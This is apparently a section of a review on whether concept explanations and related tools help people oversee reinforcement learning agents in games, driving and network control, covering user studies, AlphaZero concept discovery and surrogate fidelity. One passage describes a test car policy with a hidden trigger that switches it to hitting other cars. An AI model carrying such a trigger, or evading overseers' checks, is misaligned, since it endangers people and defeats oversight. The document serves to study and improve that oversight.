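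### Practice with examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. They used a simpler game in which a robot must reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to its opponents. Each of the 55 participants judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid.

Two groups had to draw paths on the grid before they could answer. They had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won before calling the rules valid, or one that obeyed the rules and lost before calling them invalid. For one of these groups, software also checked whether each path obeyed the rules. A control group answered without drawing any paths.

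| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between the groups were not significant. These results leave out eight people who gave up and four who did the task while thinking aloud. All groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent unacceptable for most practical uses.

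The rise from 45 to 65 per cent does not show progress, because the second experiment used a different game and offered two answers instead of three. Having fewer answers raised the score expected from guessing by 17 points. The bias towards approving did not recur, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rules were valid.

Drawing paths may have failed to help because a few good examples reveal little about all the plans that the rules allow. Participants who wrongly approved faulty rules were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed them. They had understood the rules but missed the exception. One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and check whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such borderline cases and show them to the reviewer.

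Software alone could have answered these questions, because the researchers had defined winning precisely. They used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as completing a task safely. People are needed to judge whether an agent meets those intentions, and they are unlikely to find that easier than judging whether it wins.

### Concept explanations as lessons

In at least one study, concept explanations helped people improve their own play, which is a different task from judging an agent. In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent with or without explanations, then played three more.

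In Connect 4, where players try to get four tokens in a row, the explanations named the purpose of a move, such as blocking an opponent's win. Among 75 participants, those who saw these explanations improved significantly more than those who saw only the agent's move, the move with its estimated value, or no information about the move. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game with many quick decisions, the same kind of explanation produced a significant improvement among 105 participants only when the researchers both removed concepts that were not critical at that moment and combined repeated steps. For instance, one combined explanation advised alternating between the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

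This is good evidence that people can learn from concepts if there are not too many at once. But Das and colleagues scored players with the reward functions used to train the agents. Those functions reward the concepts named in the explanations, so the participants were to some extent tested on what they had been taught.

A larger obstacle to using such explanations for oversight is that a separate model chose them without reading the agent's network. It matched each position and move to concepts that experts had defined. It can therefore describe what is good about a move even if the agent made that move for another reason, as the Pong agent did when it followed its opponent's paddle. Participants did not have to judge whether the agent was good, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed a fault.

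### Predicting the next action

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, came closer to what a monitor has to do. In their search-and-rescue game, a medic and an engineer explore rooms, clear rubble and save victims. The method works in three steps:

1. It fits a decision tree to the agent's recorded behaviour, as a surrogate.
2. For a given decision, it extracts the tests along the tree's path, such as whether a room has been explored.
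3. A language model turns those tests into a short explanation.

The researchers showed 29 people an agent's movements and asked them to predict its next action, first without an explanation and then with one. Participants predicted significantly better with these explanations than with none. They also did better than with explanations that a language model wrote from samples of the agent's behaviour, or with the tree's tests written out mechanically. Their predictions did not differ significantly from those made with a human expert's explanations, but the study was too small to establish that the two kinds of explanation are equally good.

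Participants liked the explanations based on behaviour samples about as much as those based on the tree, although the sample-based ones were much less useful for prediction. In interviews, some said they had accepted an explanation that did not fit the agent's strategy because it could have been valid for another agent. Participants also could not reliably detect statements that the language model had made up.

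This is worrying because language models tend to describe the behaviour they expect. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 situations in which an agent that prioritised exploration made a move that would also have suited an agent that prioritised rescue. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 per cent of cases when it was given the decision tree's tests, but in none without them, because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. Those wrong explanations would still have seemed sensible to an overseer.

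Explanations have also helped people make correct predictions about groups of agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a user study in which participants answered more prediction questions correctly with the paper's explanations than with a baseline method. Each participant tried both.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Explanations helped most in a task that resembles correcting an agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simulated world with odd recipes, some requiring lava. They then changed something in the world, such as the location of an ingredient, so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had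 a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

All 70 participants saw a video of the attempt and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the right action. These pictures came from a "reverse world model", a network trained alongside the agent to predict the previous state from the next state and the action between them.

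| What had changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four cases | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The group with pictures took no longer and reported less mental effort. It also reported more trust in the system, which may not be a good result, because everyone had just watched four unsuccessful or inefficient attempts.

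The improvement in accuracy is impressive, but the agents were unusually easy to explain. Singh and colleagues trained each one in a single unchanging world so that any change would confuse it. The agent therefore mostly "expected" that original world, and participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. A plain picture of the kitchen before the change might have worked nearly as well, but the study didn't test this. The reverse world model would be more valuable for an agent with varied training, which has no single "before" picture.

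In these cases, the fault was also a change in the surroundings, which is easier to see than a flaw in the policy. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses a task closer to an inspector's job. Its simulated car drives normally until a certain event occurs, then switches to a second policy that tries to hit other cars. Participants must work out what triggers the switch, either by exploring the agent's behaviour with an interactive tool or by watching selected highlights.

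### When more explanation means worse predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested whether adding a second explanation helps in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. Their participants were 124 students who had never taken a course in AI. The agent played a strategy game in which it chose which of several objects to attack. Each student saw saliency maps, "reward bars", both, or no explanation.

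Reward bars divide an action's value into parts that a person can name. If c stands for a type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The agent chooses the action with the highest total, and the bars show what makes up that total. The bars are close to concept explanations because each one stands for something in the game and the agent uses its value to choose.

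At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group was given. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The group given both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group given none. Neither group given only one kind differed significantly from the group given none.

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It had sometimes acted at random during training and hit its own side, so it still predicted large losses from friendly fire even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars noticed this, and none of the participants without the bars did.

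Participants who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Those who saw both also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the bars and maps would predict. At three of the 14 decisions, this group made the worst predictions and the group without explanations made the best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant who saw both explanations tried to combine several factors and predicted incorrectly.

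At other decisions, common sense misled participants and the bars helped. The agent ignored enemy tanks, even when they threatened its allies, unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. At one such decision, 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly, and about two thirds of those who were right had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend letting people call up explanations when they need them. This seems sensible for decisions that look strange, but an overseer who feels sure of a wrong prediction has no reason to call up an explanation.

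### What a reviewer who is right 65 per cent of the time would miss

Suppose a reviewer with such accuracy checks 100 policies, of which 10 are faulty, and is right 65 per cent of the time about both sound and faulty ones. On average, the reviewer rejects 6.5 of the faulty policies and approves 3.5. Of the 90 sound policies, the reviewer approves 58.5 and rejects 31.5. The share of faulty policies falls from 10 per cent of those checked to 3.5/62, or about 5.6 per cent, of those approved, but more than a third of the sound policies are rejected.

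Another reviewer might lean towards approval and judge 85 per cent of sound policies correctly but only 45 per cent of faulty ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, this reviewer would also score 65 per cent.

| Reviewer | Faulty policies passed | Sound policies rejected | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 3.5 | 31.5 | 65 |
| Leans towards approval | 5.5 | 13.5 | 81 |
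| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The reviewer who leans towards approval misses more than half the faults but makes more correct decisions overall, because most policies are sound. Someone who approves everything has the highest overall accuracy. An authority should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on faulty policies separately, using planted faults if real ones are rare.

If two reviewers of the first type made independent mistakes, requiring both to approve would let through only 10 × 0.35² ≈ 1.2 faulty policies, though it would also reject about 52 sound ones. But reviewers who stop once they find one plan that works will tend to miss the same faults, so a second reviewer would probably catch fewer faulty policies than this calculation implies.

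## What if the agent knows things its overseers do not?

Reviewers can also all miss a fault because none of them has a concept for it. Linear probes and concept bottlenecks start from a human-written list of concepts, so an agent can pass every check on the list and still rely on a concept that isn't on it. A failed probe, like those of Lomasov and colleagues in the deep layers of a chess network, does not reveal such a concept either.

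An overseer who lacks a concept may also reject a good decision. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised both the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with a move in its second game against Lee. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing this "move 37" at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, yet the move was exceptionally strong. A supervisor who could veto moves might well have vetoed this one, even with advice from the best players available.

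### Searching for ideas that people lack

In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack and to teach it to them. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They define a concept as any unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, whether or not people can name it. Like a probe, their method represents a concept as a direction v in the activation space of one layer, but it does not require people to label positions.

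AlphaZero's tree search takes the place of the labels. For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The method then looks for the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

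In other words, the concept's score has to be at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one, and v should use as few activations as possible. In practice, the search also has to require a minimum gap between the scores, since otherwise a v of all zeros would meet the condition. Suppose a layer's three activations are (4, 2, 7) on the chosen line and (1, 2, 9) on the rejected one, and the gap must be at least 1. A weight of 1/3 on the first activation is enough. Using the third would take a weight of −1/2, which is larger in size, so the method picks the first.

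A single pair of lines would fit many possible directions, so the researchers added rejected lines that branch off later. They reversed the inequality for plans meant to prevent something. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions from its own games where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

Most of the directions the researchers found were not useful, and two filters removed them. The first tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected other positions that satisfy the same inequalities. As the student, they chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more when trained on a concept's own positions than on random positions from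 AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second filter tests for novelty by approximating v from directions typical of human games, then from the same number of directions typical of AlphaZero's games. A concept passes if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error however many directions the researchers use. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

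Neither filter guarantees exactly what an overseer would want. The novelty score shows that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but people may already know the idea and rarely get to use it. The first filter measures agreement with AlphaZero, not whether AlphaZero is right. If AlphaZero consistently misjudged some type of position, a student could learn the misjudgement and the "concept" would pass.

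### A queen sacrifice prepared by a bishop move

In one of the published puzzles, a grandmaster in the study chose to move White's bishop to e3 on move nine, which brings it into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black can drive the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. White seems to have gained nothing, since the grandmaster's move leads to the same position with the same side to move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

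The difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, which lets a bishop take the queen. White captures the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. But White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

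An overseer who checked only material would object to the sacrifice, while one who knew about provoking weaknesses would recognise part of the plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the plan's elements are familiar from other contexts but consider the combination new, which also makes it hard to name. They found links between this concept and the known concepts "space" and "recapture", but these would hardly help anyone predict the bishop move. The best description they offer for another concept is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

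A blogger on the chess website Lichess raises a different objection in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. People often recognize an idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something in the variations that follow. The grandmasters may therefore have known the concepts but calculated less well than AlphaZero. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well, because one of the main reasons for the move is a queen sacrifice four moves later. If the blogger is right, an overseer in the grandmasters' situation would gain more from a program that can check the variations than from being taught the concept.

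*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* takes the opposite approach and looks only for ideas that someone can state. A language model writes each idea as a small program that returns yes or no for any position, and the method keeps those that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Most are familiar, such as having more material or a pair of bishops, presumably because language models learn about chess from human writing. A few are unusual. One is true if the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Anyone could check whether a position meets this condition, though few players would think in these terms.

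Fifteen titled players compared these explanations with ones the same language models had written directly. They preferred the method's explanations in 59.9 per cent of 232 comparisons, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so there may be no real preference. The method also never examines the engine's network, so the reason it finds may not be the engine's.

### Teaching four grandmasters

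Schut and colleagues tested their concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles. The Lichess post names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set of concepts. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved about four puzzles per concept.
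2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
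| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but some of the gains are tiny. The third player solved eight puzzles in total. If the lessons had no effect and those eight were split between the two sets at random, at least five would be in the second set about a third of the time. The first player's result is harder to attribute to chance, since the corresponding probability is about 2 per cent.

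Performance rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes that follow this pattern and average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three times its standard error rather than seven, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

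It is also unclear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they may have learned only to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test could have settled the question. The researchers ran this comparison with their student networks but describe no equivalent for the grandmasters. Networks trained on a concept's positions also got better at random ones, so part of what they learned was evidently not specific to the concept. This suggests that a control group of players would have been worthwhile.

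Kramnik was also an unusual pupil because he had already analysed AlphaZero's play for the earlier probing study, which he co-wrote. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They have published the puzzles, so another team could add the control group, but AlphaZero and the players' individual answers remain private.

### What Go professionals have picked up

Go professionals have been learning from programs for much longer and in far greater numbers. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 from each period of roughly four years. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when one move can change the prospects of many groups and areas at once. To calculate it, they had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and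 recorded which estimates changed together.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo beat Lee, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals' tension is now close to that of the program Leela Zero. General improvement in play would not explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs improve. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when programs were still weaker than top professionals. Cerioli and colleagues point to the early search programs of that time, though a historical trend can't establish that they were the cause.

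*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) provides better evidence that people learned more than individual moves. It excludes every human move that matched the AI's best choice and finds that the quality of the remaining moves still rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared, so memorising the programs' moves cannot be the whole explanation.

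Go professionals still find complicated positions harder than programs do. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. When both sides had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, modern professionals made errors on 4.4 per cent of moves and a mixed group of tournament programs on 2.1 per cent. The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate approached 15 per cent late in the game.

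Across all positions, the comparison reverses, with 5 per cent for the professionals and 21 per cent for the programs. Programs that maximise their chance of winning often give up points to make a lead safer, and they play on in hopeless positions where a person would resign. A supervisor who judged them by points would therefore flag many moves that served their goal of winning well.

KataGo's evaluations can also be wrong, as the ring attack showed. If professionals had adopted one of its misjudgements, this measure would score it as good play.

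### Does learning from an agent help people oversee it?

The grandmaster study has the same problem, because AlphaZero's move always counted as the right answer. A player who learned to repeat AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored higher. An overseer has to recognise when the agent is wrong, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters got better at that. They might even have got worse, because people who adopt an agent's way of judging positions become less useful as an independent check on it. Go players practised with KataGo for years, and no one is known to have exploited its misjudgement of rings in that time.

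Researchers could test this by showing people positions, including some where the agent errs, and asking which moves they would veto. On the smallest chess board that Hammersborg and Strümke used, a complete search would supply the correct answers.

The participants were also far from typical supervisors, ranking in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could acquire these concepts, so they chose such players, but they acknowledge that other people might need to be taught differently. Each puzzle also took far more time to analyse than anyone monitoring a vehicle would have.

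The method also cannot provide a complete list of what an agent knows. It covers only sparse, linear directions in a few layers, assumes that a single concept explains each plan, and discards whatever the student network cannot learn. A search that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had no hidden knowledge.

However, people can't supervise an agent competently if they don't understand good play. A supervisor who considers every queen sacrifice a blunder will veto sound ones and may eventually learn to ignore such alarms. Teaching can reduce these false alarms, and it can also help a supervisor catch real errors if the lesson includes the condition that makes a move right. Someone who knows that the sacrifice in the bishop puzzle depends on the pawn being on h6 can object if the agent tries it with the pawn on h7. The Lichess post shows these two positions one after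 the other, and that contrast is probably more useful to an overseer than another example of AlphaZero being right.

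## Do concept explanations work for cars and computer networks?

A few lines of code can label a million chess positions as "in check" or not, and a researcher can recreate any of those positions exactly. In traffic, no formula can determine whether the driver ahead is aggressive, and a simulator can only approximate what that driver will do next. Unlike researchers, the safety drivers and network operators who need the explanations don't have months to study one neural network.

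Hammersborg and Strümke called classical control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, "an important next step" for their concept probes, but neither of their two follow-up papers covered these problems. One, the study of Leela, stayed with full-sized chess and added a module that hides parts of the board before the network sees them, so a hidden piece cannot have influenced the move. But the researchers had to train a new network together with this module to imitate the original, so this guarantee applies only to the new network.

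Other studies of control problems use different methods. Raman and colleagues built concepts into agents for pole balancing and insulin dosing instead of looking for concepts in agents that were already trained. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (2026) describes agents through equations fitted to their movements, without named concepts. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) fitted a readable surrogate to a policy that docks a small autonomous vessel. The surrogate runs fast enough to explain the controls in real time, but its explanations refer to the policy's input values, not to concepts.

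Pole balancing may not be a very informative test anyway, because the policy receives only four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn), and each already has a name. Concepts should be more useful when a policy receives hundreds of numbers and the relevant property depends on many of them at once, as in driving and network control.

### A driving planner with a layer of concepts

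In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) started with a finished motion planner, the part of a self-driving car that decides where to go next. Another part of the car first turns the sensor data into a list of objects. The planner then scores 146 possible paths by how closely each resembles human driving and picks the one with the highest score. It learned to score paths from 80 hours of expert driving, rather than from its own trial and error, through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do.

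For each path i, the network computes a list of activations zᵢ, and its last layer R turns them into a score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ). Kenny and colleagues replaced that layer with two new parts:

rᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

C estimates concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and R′ computes the score from those estimates alone. This adds a concept bottleneck to an existing network. The researchers trained C to match concept labels and R′ to give the best score to the path the original planner had chosen, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call the result a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. It needs labelled driving data. Many of its concepts have simple definitions, such as "close to another vehicle", which means within three metres. A concept such as "aggressive driver" would be much harder to label.

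In nearly 3,000 simulated scenarios, the change did not worsen any measure of driving performance by as much as 1 per cent. When starting from a standstill, CW-Net avoided at-fault collisions in 80.7 per cent of scenarios and the original planner in 80.3 per cent. Those are poor figures for a car, but the planner was experimental.

The concepts themselves were much less accurate. The table gives each one's precision and recall on data held back from training.

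| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | 73% | 93% |
| Approaching a stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% |
| Close to a pedestrian | 3% | 84% |
| Close to a cyclist | 0% | 42% |

Yet CW-Net chose the same path as the original planner about 94 or 95 per cent of the time. If four out of five detections of a stopped vehicle are wrong, R′ can hardly be relying on correct concepts to choose good paths. It must also rank 146 paths through the same scene using around ten concept values, so small differences between those values must carry a lot of information about the paths. This is probably the leakage that affects other concept bottlenecks. The concept values determine the decision, as Kenny and colleagues say, but the concept names may not describe what the values contain.

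Kenny and colleagues reply that a poorly separated concept is itself useful information. If a planner can't distinguish red lights from green ones, an engineer learns why it fails to stop. That is right if the planner lacks the distinction, but C could also be poor at detecting a distinction the planner represents well.

### Three surprises on a closed course

The researchers then installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by an engineer and a researcher, and a screen showed the concept values as percentages. The researchers report three situations in which these values corrected the driver's beliefs about the car.

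In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver drove the car away from them manually, then switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car drove on.

In the second case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, with no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

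The third situation involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the person. Separate rule-based systems outside the network, much like a shield, had overruled the planner and protected the cyclist. An observer who watched only the car's behaviour would have missed the dangerous fault in the planner.

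These are the best examples so far of explanations changing how someone supervises a real vehicle. In the first two cases, the concept values suggested what to test, but the convincing evidence came from moving the car and removing the cone. In the parked-car case the values could do nothing more, because the team used a variant in which C runs beside the unchanged planner and does not influence its decisions. The cone test also shows only that the cone was not the cause. To test whether the false detection was the cause, one could lower that concept's value and see whether the planner switches to driving on.

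The cyclist warning may have been partly lucky. C was right about cyclists in only 21 per cent of the held-out cases, so a low value was weak evidence that the planner had overlooked one. Slowing down was still sensible when the display did not register a cyclist in plain view.

In a fourth situation, which Kenny and colleagues left out of their main results, the car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active, as it had been beside the cone. Further analysis showed that the cause was a failure in the part of the planner that proposes paths, not the concept. The researchers suggest that the explanation helped them discover this. But a driver who had learned from the cone incident to trust this concept would have drawn the wrong conclusion about why the car braked.

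### What the online study measured

To test whether the explanations would affect other people similarly, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 people online and excluded one who failed an attention check. Participants watched videos of the events. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, while the other was told only that the car had learned from human experts. Both groups then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

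The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference was large, and it was significant for each of the three situations. But the study measured whether people gave up a wrong belief, not whether they could predict what the car would do. The researchers deliberately did not ask about the correct belief because the explanations practically stated it. The control group received no alternative account of the stop, so almost any specific explanation might have lowered its confidence in the driver's theory.

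The omitted situation supports this suspicion. Participants rated it too, and the explanation had a significant effect in the same direction even though it named the wrong cause. The study is therefore good evidence that people believe these explanations, but it doesn't show that they can tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

### Concepts for a video stream

Computer networks present a different labelling problem because people can't label measurements such as download times by looking at them, as they might label a photograph of a cat. Video streaming is one example. A streaming service divides a video into pieces a few seconds long and stores each at several levels of quality. A controller chooses the quality of the next piece. If it chooses too high a quality for the connection, the viewer's buffer (the video downloaded but not yet played) runs out and playback stops. Gelato, a controller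 trained by reinforcement learning, bases this choice on recent download times, buffer levels and similar measurements.

An earlier tool, Trustee, explains Gelato with a decision tree, but the tree has 195 decision points. Patel, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Agua*, replaced it with a surrogate built from concepts. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a survey of the field and proposes concepts, such as "rapidly depleting buffer". An operator can edit the list, and software helps to remove near-duplicates.
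2. The language model describes each recorded input in words by filling in a template.
3. A second model converts the descriptions and the concepts into lists of numbers, so that software can measure how similar they are. Each concept is then marked low, medium or high for that input.
4. A small network learns to predict these marks from the controller's own activations.
5. A linear formula learns to predict the controller's output from the result.

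If h(x) stands for the controller's activations on input x and δ for the network from step 4, the surrogate is

f′(x) = Wᵀδ(h(x)) + b,

where the weights W show how much each concept contributes to each possible output. Agua needs the language model only for training, so a mistaken description of one input doesn't directly corrupt the explanation of another.

In one example, Gelato chose low quality even though the buffer was recovering. Agua attributed the choice mainly to "extreme network degradation". This is consistent with the measured download times, which had recently risen from one second to three before falling to two. Agua can also explain why Gelato did not choose medium quality. That choice would have required more weight on "moderate network throughput".

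The language model's labels are less reliable than the code that detects a check in chess. Patel and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of 16 inputs and compared them with the language model's. On average, the two sets shared a little over 70 per cent of their five strongest concepts. In a published example, the language model said the quality of the upcoming video stabilised halfway through a list of numbers that fell from start to finish. Occasional errors may average out during training, but consistent ones would give a concept the wrong meaning.

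### From unstable traffic to a repair

Patel and colleagues also applied Agua to Aurora, a reinforcement-learned congestion controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared connection. At each step, Aurora can change the rate to anywhere from half to double its current value. Sending too fast makes data queue up and get lost, while sending too slowly wastes capacity.

Aurora's sending rate swung up and down while the network seemed stable. Explaining single decisions helped little because Aurora makes them within milliseconds, so the researchers averaged Agua's explanations over longer intervals and plotted them beside the sending rate. The rate fell sharply whenever the main concept was "rapidly increasing latency" (delay before data arrives), and recovered with "decreasing packet loss".

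They concluded that Aurora was overreacting to brief changes in delay because it had too little information about what was normal. They added the average delay to its inputs, extended its record of past measurements from 10 steps to 15, and retrained it. The new controller stayed steady near the connection's full capacity.

The explanation led the researchers from a visible fault to a specific change in what the controller observes, which is what a useful explanation should do for correction. But they also lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration during training, so we can't tell which change solved the problem. Retraining Aurora with only the new training settings would have helped separate the effects. The researchers also did the diagnosis themselves, so the example doesn't show whether a network operator would have reached the same conclusion.

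The concepts can also help choose training data. This requires less trust in the explanations, because the concepts only have to sort recordings into useful groups, not describe how Gelato makes decisions. Gelato was originally trained on data from 2021. Patel and colleagues used Agua to find that conditions such as "volatile network throughput" had become more common on viewers' connections by 2024. They then retrained Gelato only on recordings of conditions that had been too rare in the old data. This version ended up giving viewers a better experience than one retrained on all the new data, even after the latter had trained for more than 10 million steps.

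### What 93 per cent fidelity means

Patel and colleagues evaluate Agua mainly by its fidelity, the share of n test inputs for which the surrogate and the controller give the same output:

F = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = f′(xᵢ)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. They summarise the results as 93 to 99 per cent. The table shows the version that used GPT-4o, which slightly exceeded that range on one task.

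| Controller | Number of concepts | Fidelity of Trustee's full tree | Fidelity of Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video quality) | 16 | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Aurora (congestion) | 8 | 21.5% | 93.6% |
| LUCID (detecting attacks on a network) | 10 | 99.1% | 100% |

LUCID learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. Its perfect score comes from 450 test inputs.

On Aurora, Agua predicts the controller's output much better than Trustee's decision tree does, but Agua has the easier task. The tree has to get from raw measurements to a decision, while Agua starts from the controller's own activations, which already contain much of the computation, so its success is not very surprising.

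High fidelity also doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Agua passes 24 numbers to its final formula, three levels for each of eight concepts, and these could carry a lot of information under almost any labels. When Patel and colleagues used very few concepts, fidelity was about as low as for a surrogate that always gives the most common output, and it rose as they added more. Better coverage of the controller's reasons would produce this pattern, but having more numbers might produce it too. Retraining Agua with the concept labels shuffled between inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

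The researchers recognise some of these limits. In an earlier paper, *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024), they noted that fidelity doesn't measure whether an explanation is useful in practice. They also acknowledge that Agua's explanation may not be the controller's actual reasoning if several routes lead to the same output.

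### A surrogate that is wrong only about cyclists

Suppose engineers want to explain a controller that decides whether a delivery van should brake. They record 1,000 decisions and fit a surrogate with a single concept, "obstacle ahead". The best rule it can learn is to brake if there is an obstacle and otherwise drive on.

| Situation | Decisions | Controller | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 770 | Drives on | Drives on |
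| Stopped vehicle ahead | 200 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Cyclist ahead | 30 | Drives on | Brakes |

The surrogate agrees with the controller in 970 of the 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 97 per cent. This looks good against a simple baseline, since a surrogate that never braked would score 80 per cent. Yet the explanation is wrong in every case with a cyclist, and its errors hide the danger, so an overseer who read it would approve a van that runs cyclists over.

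Recording a million decisions in the same proportions would not change the result. Reporting fidelity separately for each kind of situation would change it, but only if somebody thought to count cyclists as a kind. It is easier to look at the 30 disagreements, because an engineer would see that they all involve cyclists without having suspected it beforehand. Reports on surrogates should therefore describe where the two policies disagree as well as how often.

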